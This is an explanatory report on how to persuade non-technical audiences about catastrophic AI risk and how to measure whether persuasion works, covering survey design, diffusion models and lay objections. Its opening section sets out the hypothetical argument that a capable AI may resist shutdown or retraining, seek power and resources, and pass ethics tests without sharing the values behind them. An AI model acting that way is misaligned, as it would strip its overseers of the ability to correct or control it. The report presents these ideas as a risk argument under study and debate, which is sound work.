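# Persuading non-technical audiences about AI risk, one person at a time and at scale

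## What is to be conveyed, to whom, and how a change of mind is measured

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Some people who build and study AI think this risk is serious enough to call for new laws, international agreements or a halt to part of the research. Any such measure would need the support of voters and lawmakers, most of whom have no training in AI. It has proved hard to explain the danger to them and to find out whether an explanation worked.

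AI could cause harm on that scale in more than one way. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a news report on a public dispute over extinction forecasts, lists people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, and AI systems escaping their makers' control. Listeners need little explanation of the weapons risk because they are already familiar with dangerous people using dangerous tools, but they need an argument for why AI systems might escape control.

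### The argument in four steps

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from an American non-profit, states the case in two sentences. It says that many experts expect AIs far smarter and more powerful than people before long, and that there is a good chance people will not be able to control them. A listener who asks why control should fail needs a longer version. One of the most strongly worded is *The Problem*, an introductory essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California.

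The listener first has to accept that AI may exceed people at nearly all mental work, a level researchers call superintelligence. MIRI sees no reason why progress should stop at human ability. AI took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals at the board game Go to never losing to the strongest. Developers can also add computing power to a machine far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain. A sceptic can reply that Go, unlike most of life, has fixed rules. The claim that AI may reach superintelligence is a forecast, and results in board games can't settle it.

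The next step is to explain that developers today write a learning procedure and run it on large amounts of data, letting it adjust the system's internal numbers until the outputs score well. Because they do not write the system's behaviour line by line, there is usually no faulty line for an engineer to find and correct when it behaves oddly. MIRI quotes a television interview in which the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton explained that nobody fully understands the result. When the interviewer objected that people had designed it, Hinton answered that they had designed only the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution.

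This leads to the claim that an AI's aims may differ from ours. An "aim" here means the outcome a system's behaviour steers towards, and it requires no feelings. A chess program, for example, steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. Training rewards good behaviour, but different aims can produce the same good behaviour in training and different behaviour later. MIRI compares this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which led people to nourishing food until they invented junk food. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) records an objection raised at a Harvard book talk, that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret what people want. MIRI's essay gives a partial answer, that a system can give the right answers on an ethics test without sharing the values behind them.

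The last step in the argument is that a capable system that strongly pursues its present aim has a reason to prevent people from switching it off or retraining it, because either would make it achieve less of that aim, almost whatever the aim is. This doesn't require any fear of death. People can overrule a weak system, but they may not be able to overrule one much more capable than they are, and then the usual way of making technology safe, which is to let it fail and repair it, no longer works. Many specialists reject this step. Of the 111 AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly.

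The argument so far ends at permanent loss of control. MIRI extends it to extinction, arguing that more resources and power make nearly any aim easier to reach, which puts such a system in conflict with people over both.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. A listener who gives each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 24%. To reach 90%, the listener would need to be more than 97% confident in each step, on average. Two people can therefore both find every step plausible and still be far apart on the conclusion.

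### How far experts agree

Experts disagree about how likely these outcomes are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that loss of control could be extremely severe, but that its likelihood is uncertain and expert opinion on it "varies greatly". MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Field cites estimates of 99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun.

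Estimates from surveys of larger groups fall in between. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares use as a benchmark, the median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high estimates. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports expert forecasts of a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI advances rapidly up to 2030, and a 2% chance if it advances slowly. Much of the disagreement about the danger may therefore come from different expectations of how fast AI will advance.

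Direct evidence has not settled how plausible loss of control is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, scored the existing tests of AI systems and rated loss of control as having "weak plausibility". The review attributes this score to the immaturity of the tests and warns against reading it as a finding of low risk. Other critics, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, object to the whole topic because they think speculation about extinction draws attention away from discrimination, lost privacy and other harms that AI already causes.

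One explanation for the split, suggested by Field's survey, is that people differ in how well they know the AI safety literature. Respondents' answers fell into two clusters, which treated AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and those in the "tool" cluster knew less of the literature. But the correlations are modest, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. The correlations also don't show that reading the literature would change anyone's mind, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read it.

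### The CAIS statement and the lay audience

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People could sign it even if they disagreed widely about how probable extinction was. According to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Meta's leaders did not sign. CAIS's *Statement on AI Risk*, the page that hosts the text, gives two purposes: to make the most severe risks easier to talk about, and to show everyone how many experts take them seriously.

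Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* cites an early survey in which 59% of Americans agreed with the statement. This agreement is hard to interpret. The statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% can both endorse it. It also describes reducing that risk as "a" priority, so people can agree without having to give anything up.

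A lay audience means people without training in AI. Field set a low bar for expertise, either graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional work in it, but most surgeons, judges and members of any parliament would still count as lay people. Lay people may already be familiar with the subject. Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares analysed, 73 had already encountered at least a moderate amount of the argument, so results from this group may not apply to people who have never heard it.

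### Five things that "persuaded" can mean

Suppose Ruth, who manages a pharmacy, has read a long article about AI risk and found it convincing. A pollster then asks her five questions.

| Sense of "persuaded" | Question | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Believing the risk is real | Could AI one day cause human extinction? | Yes, definitely |
| Giving it a probability | How likely is that this century? | 10% |
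| Worrying about it | How often does it trouble you? | Rarely |
| Ranking it above other issues | Where does AI come among ten issues facing the country? | Eighth; rent comes first |
| Acting on it | Have you written to a lawmaker, given money or changed your vote because of it? | No |

Ruth is being consistent, because she thinks the danger is real in the way that she thinks a large earthquake is real. A campaign that counts believers will count her as a success, even though she will never write to her senator. People also don't have to move through the five senses in order. A neighbour who thinks extinction is nonsense might still write to that senator about AI because of a data centre at the end of the road.

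Each sense is hard to measure in its own way. The probabilities people report depend on how they are asked to answer. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts found that, even before reading any argument, people gave substantially lower odds of doom when they chose from buttons than when they answered in other ways. One of the researchers suspected that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers look respectable.

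A probability can also mean different things to the speaker and the listener. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios observed that people inside a lab may use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody outside would board a plane with those odds of crashing. Ruth's 10% could be an expression of uncertainty or a literal estimate of the risk. Pollsters can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking about worry directly, as Rethink Priorities (2023) did when it asked US adults separate questions about worry and extinction.

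Ranking measures salience, or how high an issue stands among the things a person cares about, and the result depends heavily on whether the questioner names the issue. According to the Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire design*, 58% of voters polled after the 2008 US election picked the economy as the issue that mattered most when it was on a list, but only 35% named it when they answered in their own words. Listing an unfamiliar issue such as AI risk could raise its share even more. Specialists' ratings and rankings also differ. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth among the risks they chose as top concerns but twentieth for severity, although only experts in a given risk rated its severity.

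### Before, after, and compared with what

The simplest way to look for a change of mind is a pre-post survey, which asks people the same questions before and after a talk or article. Kestin and Soares ran one at the Harvard event, where Soares, MIRI's president, was the speaker. They asked people for a probability, how confident they were in it, and whether they agreed with the CAIS statement. They did not ask about worry or action, and had no comparison group.

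Some invented numbers show why that matters. Five hundred people read an article on AI risk. Before it, 40% of them call the risk real; afterwards 52% do, a rise of 12 points. Another 500, whom a coin toss picked from the same pool, read an article of the same length about gardening, and their figure goes from 40% to 49%. The gardening article did not teach them about AI. Perhaps an alarming story broke that afternoon, or the first round of questions set them thinking. The same influences were at work on the first group, so the estimate of what the AI article did is

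(52 − 40) − (49 − 40) = 3 points.

Without the second group, the organisers would have reported an effect four times too large. The alarming story in the example is realistic. The row that Hubinger joined began when a colleague, Jacob Coxon, published a resignation post that drew over 110 million views. Any survey taken before and after that week would have picked up some of the post's influence.

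The share of an audience that calls the risk real can rise even when nobody changes their mind. If 100 people attend a lecture, 50 of them call the risk real, and 20 of the doubters leave before the second survey, the share rises from 50% to 62.5% (50 out of 80). Kestin and Soares avoided this error by analysing only people who answered both surveys. That left 89 of the about 180 people in the hall, and Kestin and Soares could not know how the others' views would have changed.

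The gardening readers are a control group, and the coin toss makes the study a randomised experiment. If people chose their own article, those who picked the one on AI would differ from the others before reading it. Because the coin toss assigns the articles, researchers can read a difference between the groups as the effect of the article plus random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains. With 500 people in each group and no true effect, noise alone would make the two "after" figures differ by three points or more about one time in three.

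Random assignment helps show what caused a change only when researchers compare the groups they assigned. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of five reading packets and analysed 815 responses. They compared four of the packets with one another. They judged the fifth, a set of warnings about catastrophic AI, only by how its 97 readers changed, which makes that part of the study a pre-post survey. On some topics, including loss of control, they also asked different questions before and after, so views could have appeared to shift just because the second set of questions was easier to agree with.

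### The pull to agree and to please

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured this tendency by giving half their respondents a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 60% of one group agree that AI threatens humanity, and 50% of the other group disagree that AI poses no threat to humanity. Without this tendency, the two figures would match. Hill and Roberts assume it is equally strong for both statements, which puts the corrected figure halfway between them, at 55%.

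The size of the gap depends on the quality of the survey panel. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) repeated the test on political rumours and found a gap of about 5 points on a good panel, against 10 to 15 on a poor one full of careless or fraudulent answers. Pew's guide warns that less educated people agree more readily, but Cruz and colleagues found no link with education on the good panel. They recommend showing people both statements and asking which is more likely to be true. The CAIS statement's usual agree-or-disagree format doesn't guard against this bias. The bias has less effect on measurements of change, because a constant tendency to agree raises the "before" and "after" figures alike.

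The wish to please is harder to deal with, because it can grow between the two surveys. Someone who has just read an article on extinction can guess what the questioner hopes to hear, while someone who has read about gardening cannot, so politeness can look like persuasion even in a randomised comparison. AI Impacts tried a better control. It introduced one text, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text argued only that AI might contribute a good deal to music production. This text ranked third from the bottom at raising readers' probabilities of doom, but third from the top when they rated how compelling it was. Such ratings therefore seem to be a poor measure of whether an argument changed people's minds.

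Demand effects seem small in online experiments. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, told different groups to expect opposite results and found no evidence, across more than 12,000 respondents, that people changed their answers to match. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the wider evidence and judged that their impact is likely to be limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

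People may feel more pressure over their answers in a lecture hall than on a stranger's web form. Pew's guide notes that people shade their answers more when an interviewer is present, and at Harvard the speaker who had just made the case was still in the room. Kestin and Soares concede that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher risk. Their anonymous poll would have eased that pressure, but their data cannot show how much remained.

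## The argument that individuals must be persuaded before the public

The people in the Harvard survey had chosen to spend an evening hearing about AI risk, but a national campaign has to persuade people who would rather watch something else. Some advocates make what this report calls the sequencing argument, that the way to reach these people is to learn to convince one person, then a roomful, and only then buy advertising.

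The argument is only that advocates must succeed in persuading individuals before they can persuade the public. It is not a plan to convert a whole country by conversation. An advocate who talked to ten strangers every working day would reach about 2,500 a year, and the United States has more than 260 million adults. There are at least four reasons to believe the argument, and a person can reject any one of them and still accept the others.

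| Version | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | A conversation gives the speaker more time and attention than an advertisement does, and the listener can ask questions. Anything an advertisement can say, a person can say in conversation. | A case that fails in conversation will fail as an advertisement. |
| Learning | Campaigners improve a message by finding out which step lost the listener. Individuals and narrow groups reveal this, and a national average hides it. | Campaigners should practise on individuals and narrow groups before paying for a national campaign. |
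| Transmission | People take their views largely from people they know, who can pass on only what they have accepted themselves. | A campaign needs convinced people in many social circles before the public will move. |
| Thresholds | Most people join a cause only once enough others have joined. | Campaigners must win the earliest supporters one at a time, because there is no crowd yet to attract them. |

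### Feasibility

The argument that people could lose control of AI has four steps, and a listener can get stuck on any of them. In conversation, the speaker can see where the listener is stuck and try another example. A thirty-second advertisement has room for only about 75 words and the listener cannot ask questions, so the same argument should be less persuasive in that format.

Advocates disagree about how well these conversations go. Noah Wilson, who writes about AI outreach, struggled to get friends and family to see catastrophic AI risk as more than science fiction. They often replied that people always predict disaster from new technology and it never comes. Other advocates say strangers accept the danger quite readily.

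Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, said in 2022 that he had asked at least 19 people to make the case to him for working on the problem, and judged that only two gave an argument without a clear flaw. A common weakness was having no good answer when he pointed out that a language model of the time mostly did what its users wanted, and asked why a larger one should be different. Shah is an expert, so an argument that fails with him might still convince a layperson. But his result suggests that many of the people who would staff a mass campaign could not yet argue their case well.

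The weaker premise is that a conversation can do anything an advertisement can. A conversation can use the same words, but an advertisement also has pictures and perhaps a famous face, and it can run ten times in a month. A person in a conversation also has a reason to resist that a television viewer lacks, because agreeing means losing an argument.

A run of failed conversations is good evidence that a case won't win over a majority, but it doesn't rule out winning a few per cent, which may be enough for a close election or a letter-writing campaign. An advertisement that reaches 100 million people and convinces 1% of them wins a million supporters. An advocate with the same success rate has an 82% chance of convincing nobody in twenty conversations, and will probably decide that the case is hopeless. By the usual 95% standard, twenty failures in a row rule out only success rates above about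 14%.

Advertisers could also use a shorter case that skips most of the steps. Kross (2024), in *Is principled mass-outreach possible, for AGI X-risk?*, proposes telling people that companies are trying to build something smarter than humans, that the best experts disagree about the danger, and that slowing down needlessly would be a much smaller mistake than letting everyone die. A viewer can follow this in thirty seconds because it doesn't explain how AI works. Kross intends it for people who pay little attention to politics and are content to leave complicated subjects to others, but offers no data on whether it would persuade them.

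A direct test would try several versions of the case, each in conversation and as a short video, on randomly assigned people. If the versions that fail in conversation also fail on video, the feasibility argument holds. A video that persuaded many viewers after the same case had failed in conversation would be strong evidence against it.

### Learning

Mikhail Samin has argued the case with Uber drivers and parliamentary staff, and has built a chatbot to do the same. He compares a mass campaign to a bad way of training a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI. Developers normally trace each error back through the network to find which of its internal numbers contributed. Samin imagines a developer who sees only the average error over a huge batch of examples. They can change something and check whether the average moved, but they can't tell where the errors came from. A campaigner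 with a national poll has much the same problem. Samin thinks the way to find out what would make a good Super Bowl commercial is to learn what works for each of many narrow groups.

Suppose that one person in five will object that engineers can simply switch a dangerous AI off. The chance that at least one of ten listeners raises this is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

After a week of conversations the campaigner very probably knows about the objection and has tried out a few replies.

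Now suppose the campaigner skips the conversations and polls two versions of an advertisement, one of which leaves 50% of viewers convinced and the other 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the pollster needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,000 people in each group.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the products in the middle bracket measure how much yes-or-no answers vary. The pollster divides by the square of the difference, so a difference half as large would need four times as many people. The campaigner would then know which version was better, but not why.

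The comparison is a little unfair, because it is much easier to discover that an objection exists, and ten conversations can do that. They are a poor way to estimate how common the objection is. If two of ten listeners raise it, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Ten conversations are even less useful for judging whether the new reply works.

Samin's point about narrow groups is stronger. Suppose small-business owners make up a tenth of the public, and a new explanation raises agreement among them from 50% to 60% but has no effect on anyone else. The national average rises by one point, and the pollster again needs 39,000 people per group to detect the change. A test on business owners alone needs fewer than 400 per group. If the explanation also lowers agreement by ten points among another tenth of the public, the national average stays the same, and a pollster who looks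 only at that average will miss both effects, however large the poll.

But campaigners get much less reliable feedback than developers do. Developers can measure a network's errors exactly, while listeners may not know what put them off, or may be too polite to say. "It sounds like science fiction" can mean "I don't trust you". Praise is no more reliable. Readers in the AI Impacts study gave high marks to a text about music that did little to raise their estimates of doom. Listeners are also seldom a random sample, so a hundred conversations on the street could miss an objection that is common mainly among people who never stop to talk to strangers.

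Advocates who approach only a few people may also give up too early. *The social alignment problem*, an essay in favour of public outreach, opens with an engineer in prison who finds a bomb in a closet and shouts to two passing guards. They laugh, so the engineer tries to defuse it alone. If half the guards in the prison would have listened, two guards picked at random would still both laugh a quarter of the time.

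The learning argument predicts that conversations produce better messages. To test this, two teams with the same budget could each write an advertisement, one working from conversations and the other from poll averages, and an outsider could show both to new viewers. If the team that held conversations did no better, this version of the argument would lose most of its support. Even if that team did better, campaigners might not need to meet people face to face, because Samin's comparison requires individual errors, and a large survey with a comment box collects those too.

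### Transmission

In the 1940s the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues studied how Americans decided whom to vote for, and noticed how often people mentioned other people. In *His Master's Voice*, Katz (2022) recalls the suspicion that some of these everyday "opinion leaders" followed politics in the media more closely than the people they influenced. This became the two-step flow hypothesis, that ideas often pass "from radio and print to opinion leaders" and from them to less active people. *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* reviewed several later studies and found the hypothesis largely corroborated, though much refined. The best known, published by Katz and Lazarsfeld in 1955, traced influence among women in Decatur, Illinois, over shopping, fashion, films and public affairs.

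Two-step flow supports only part of the argument for persuading individuals first. It gives campaigners a reason to care whether people can repeat the case to a friend, but its first step is a broadcast. Campaigners who accept the theory could put the message on television straight away and rely on opinion leaders in the audience to pass it on.

How far a view spreads depends on how many others each convinced person convinces. If the average is one half, a thousand successful conversations lead to 500 more conversions, then 250, and so on, for a total of 2,000. If the average is nine tenths, the total is 10,000. To reach millions from the same start, each person has to convince an average of about one other or more. A campaign could estimate this average by surveying the friends of people it had convinced. That would be a better guide to whether conversations can ever reach the public than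 the conversations' success rate.

Some things also need more than one contact to spread. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) distinguishes simple contagions, such as flu, where each new contact has the same chance of passing it on, from complex contagions, where hearing from several different people makes each contact more persuasive. A belief that sounds strange, or that might embarrass the person who holds it, is plausibly a complex contagion, because it is easier to dismiss one odd friend than four.

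In an online experiment that the sociologist Damon Centola published in 2010, about 54% of people joined a health forum in networks where their contacts also knew one another, against 38% in networks with random ties. For a campaign on AI risk, this would suggest recruiting many supporters in one workplace or congregation before moving on to the next.

Wan and colleagues found that this advice holds less often than people had thought. In their model, each contact with a convinced neighbour has a low chance of persuading someone until that person has heard from a set number of different neighbours, and a higher chance after that. In their example, three people start out convinced in a network where everyone has six neighbours. If the ties are random, the three reach 14 others, each of whom hears from only one of them. If the ties are clustered, they reach only six, but some of those hear from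 two or three.

Suppose the first two contacts each have a 20% chance of success and the third has an 80% chance. In the first round, the random network then yields 14 × 0.20 = 2.8 new supporters on average. In the clustered network, two people hear from one supporter, two from two and two from all three, which gives

2 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.87 ≈ 2.9.

Clustered ties provide more reinforcement but less reach, so the two networks perform almost equally well. Wan and colleagues found that, over the whole range of settings, random ties usually spread a behaviour at least as far as clustered ones. Even in the conditions that suited clusters best, they did better by a margin of 5% in only 22% of the range. Clusters did well mainly when almost nobody acted after a single contact and almost everybody did after several. That may describe how people join a protest, but it poorly describes how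 they learn that some scientists are worried.

*Cause exploration prizes expanding communication about AGI* favours first convincing respected experts in other fields, such as neuroscience or philosophy, because many AI researchers have a conflict of interest. A contributor to *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* doubted that technical arguments would do much to persuade even engineers. They thought a typical Google engineer is affected much more by being accused of working for a harmful corporation than by any argument about uncontrollable AI.

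Famous people may be hard to win early. According to *Analysing the Social Spread of Behaviour (2020)*, the best-connected people in a network can be among the last to take up a complex contagion. One reason is that some people adopt something only after a certain share of their contacts have. If that share is a quarter, a person with 20 contacts needs five of them to adopt it first, while a celebrity with 2,000 needs 500.

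The cleanest test of the transmission version would survey the friends of the people advocates talk to, rather than those people themselves. Researchers could randomly choose half of a set of towns, send advocates to hold conversations there, and then survey the participants' friends. If the friends' views did not change, this version would fail, even if the conversations had persuaded many participants.

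### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each member of a crowd a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be chanting before that person joins in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts chanting, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are chanting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by somebody with threshold 2, nobody joins the first person. This replacement raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference too small to detect in an opinion poll.

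In the second crowd, an advocate could change the outcome with a single conversation, by getting any one of the 99 silent people to join in regardless of how many others are chanting. Two people would then be chanting, so the people with threshold 2 would start, and the chant would spread to everyone. This is the strongest support that the threshold model gives to the idea of starting with individuals.

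This chain reaction requires a contrived crowd, though, and other things could start it just as well. A piece of news that lowered everybody's threshold by one would set the whole square chanting. A loudspeaker announcement that two people had already started would do the same, even if it were false, because people respond to what they think others are doing. Psychologists call this social proof, meaning that people treat the views of others, especially their peers, as evidence. Publishing a list of supporters, which is a kind of broadcast, uses the same effect. The CAIS statement was partly an attempt to show how many experts were worried, and ControlAI, a campaign group, has built a list of supporters in the British Parliament by briefing lawmakers individually.

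Advocates have argued about whether street protests can start such a spread. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* describes a protest as a way to set off a "signaling cascade", in which people discover how many others agree with them. On this view, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, was protesting too early because few people yet held the opinion that a protest would reveal. A defender replied that big protests grow out of small ones and that critics had no evidence of a backlash. Another participant said that attendance in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40, although the group had expanded to other cities. In Granovetter's terms, attendance could have stayed flat because the next person to join would do so only once several hundred others had, or because very few people have seen the protests.

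That ambiguity is a general problem with threshold explanations. *Threshold Models of Social Influence (2009)* lists uses such as explaining social movements and political uprisings. But nobody can see a threshold directly, so after any failure someone can always claim there was a gap somewhere.

An experiment could avoid this by varying the number of supporters that people see. A campaign could ask lawmakers to sign a statement and show each of them, at random, a true list of either 5 or 50 earlier signatories. If the longer list brought in no more signatures, thresholds would not matter much here. The sequencing argument also depends on whether only a personal approach could have won the first few signatories. The campaign could test that by sending some of these potential signatories a letter instead.

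### Publics that moved anyway

Critics of all four versions can point out that films, famous people and events have changed public opinion without such preparation. In 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and President Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. But the film had advantages that a film about AI would lack. Its viewers already knew what a nuclear bomb does to a city, and a protest movement had brought perhaps a million people to a rally in New York the year before.

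The effect of an event may depend on similar groundwork. One participant in the argument over protests recalled that Germans protested in large numbers after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, while people in other countries did almost nothing, and attributed the difference to Germany's existing environmental movement. Even so, an event can replace a good deal of argument. Somebody who finds loss of control far-fetched may think again after reading about a small real case, and American opinion of AI shifted more in 2026 than private conversations could explain. But campaigners can't schedule an event or choose what people will conclude from it.

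As for famous messengers, *Effective AI Outreach*, an essay that calls for a mass movement, cites the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause. No pause followed, but the essay credits the letter with making AI risk a subject for governments and so leading to a summit in Britain and an executive order in the United States. The letter's share of the credit is hard to judge, because ChatGPT had become hugely popular in the months before it. The letter also fits the transmission version fairly well, since it carried weight because well-known researchers had signed it, and something had already convinced each of them.

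Voters might also get involved because of concerns other than catastrophic risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that present worries about money and fairness may bring catastrophic risk into public discussion, after years in which the AI safety field deliberately excluded the public. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the outlet that people feel these worries now, and that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. A movement could grow this way before most of its members had thought much about extinction. It might then press for measures that protect jobs but do nothing to keep AI under human control.

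Another objection is that even when conversations go well, their success may not carry over to a public campaign. Suppose listeners get stuck on four different points, with a quarter of them stuck on each. A good speaker can find out which point is troubling a listener and address it, so each conversation needs only one explanation. An advertisement with room for one explanation would help only a quarter of its viewers. It would also have to withstand replies from opponents, who took no part in the conversations. A campaigner can still learn from the conversations where people get stuck and roughly who gets stuck on each point. But the script will probably need to be rewritten, then tested on people who have never met its author.

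The last objection is that there may be no time to persuade individuals first. *Effective AI Outreach* says that most people now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, to arrive soon, and concludes that the movement has to start at once. This is a much bigger problem for versions of the argument that wait for a belief to spread from friend to friend across a whole country than for those that require only a few conversations. Ten conversations take a week, and even a campaigner who thinks only two years remain has time for a month of them. Spreading a belief across a country could take longer than the two years, so a campaigner in a hurry would have to advertise while the conversations were still going on.

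### The cost of a bad first message

Kross thinks the first thing people hear about a subject sets the terms of later discussion, so the first mass message on AI risk has to be right. If he is correct, mistakes do far more harm at scale. An advocate who explains the danger badly in a private conversation loses one listener and can do better with the next, while a campaign that explains it badly on national television may spend years correcting the impression.

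One reader replied to Kross that for some audiences it was already too late. Many of the less technical people this reader knew saw AI as mass theft from artists, and stopped listening as soon as anyone suggested that the technology was powerful. Newspapers have also carried warnings of extinction from AI since at least 2023. Many people would therefore already have an impression of AI risk before a new campaign reached them, which weakens the case for waiting until the message is perfect.

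People can also take in only half of a message. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes an advocate who wants to convince a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger without first believing that AI could be powerful, so the advocate starts there. The friend absorbs only that part, which is easier to understand, and tries to help the country they favor build powerful AI first. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says he has seen this happen in several important cases. He worries most about governments, especially national security officials, who are used to thinking about staying ahead of other countries.

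Karnofsky's story is about two friends talking, so starting with individuals doesn't by itself prevent the misunderstanding, but it does give the speaker a chance to notice it and keep talking. He wants listeners to be able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed discussion, and he expects this to work better with people who hear from the speaker often than with people who see one viral post. Campaigners could check for the problem by asking people, before and after a message, whether their own country should build advanced AI faster or more slowly. If a message raised both worry and support for going faster, it would be having the effect he fears.

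Shah would object to mass outreach even if it succeeded in alarming people. Based on his 19 tests, he guessed that about 50 people in the world could make a case to him that was not clearly flawed. A campaign with hundreds of advocates would therefore spread mostly bad arguments, and its organizers would be hoping that "a mass delusion of incorrect beliefs that implies that AGI is risky" might slow AI down. He thought this would probably do more harm than good, because people with wrong beliefs about a danger support useless remedies. For example, if the public thought the problem with AI was unreliability, governments might agree to keep it away from nuclear weapons and then ignore warnings about general-purpose systems that did not control any weapons.

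How much supporters' understanding matters depends on what the campaign wants. Voters who support a halt for muddled reasons still add to the pressure for one, but a law that separates dangerous systems from harmless ones needs supporters who can tell when a lobbyist has made it ineffective. Kross largely shared Shah's expectation that mass outreach would spread bad beliefs, but still thought an honest version was worth trying. Shah expected people to take the risk much more seriously over time, as AI became more vivid to them and campaigners persisted. He often saw his own job as spreading some accurate beliefs among the many others.

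## Why lay listeners turn the argument down

In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and had them explain their answers in their own words. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Two researchers sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and a comment could fall under more than one.

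| Theme | Share of the 342 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | "It will only do as programed" |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
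| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | "a little too many sci fi movies" |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | "how it could possibly achieve it without a physical body" |

These percentages are shares of the people who disagreed. The 23% who gave disbelief in extinction from AI as their reason were about 80 people, or 7% of everyone in the study. One reader mistakenly concluded that only 23% of people disbelieved in it, but others may have disbelieved without writing so.

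The statement probably prompted many of the complaints about priorities by comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Somebody who finds that comparison absurd might still back a law on AI. But many people also named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Among refusers, 43.3% of those under about 30 put other problems first, compared with 27.8% of those who were older, though the researchers had not predicted this difference.

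Events since 2023 have weakened some of these reasons more than others. One person could not see AI as a threat when Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take down a text message. Another thought AI was just taking information and rewriting it. AI systems now carry out long software projects and prove new theorems, so neither remark is accurate now. The idea that AI does nothing without a person's instruction is also less convincing, since companies now sell AI agents that work for hours on their own. It is still an open question whether people could switch off a system far more capable than they are. Progress in AI also doesn't address the objection that climate change matters more.

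People's stated reasons for rejecting the argument may not be their real ones. Rethink Priorities warned that respondents may not have known what moved them, and may have written down whatever made sense of their answer afterwards. Someone who objects that an AI has no body may therefore just find another objection after learning that it could pay people to act for it. Researchers could test this by answering one objection for a random half of a sample and seeing whether that half agreed with the argument more than the other half did.

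### Too many unfamiliar steps

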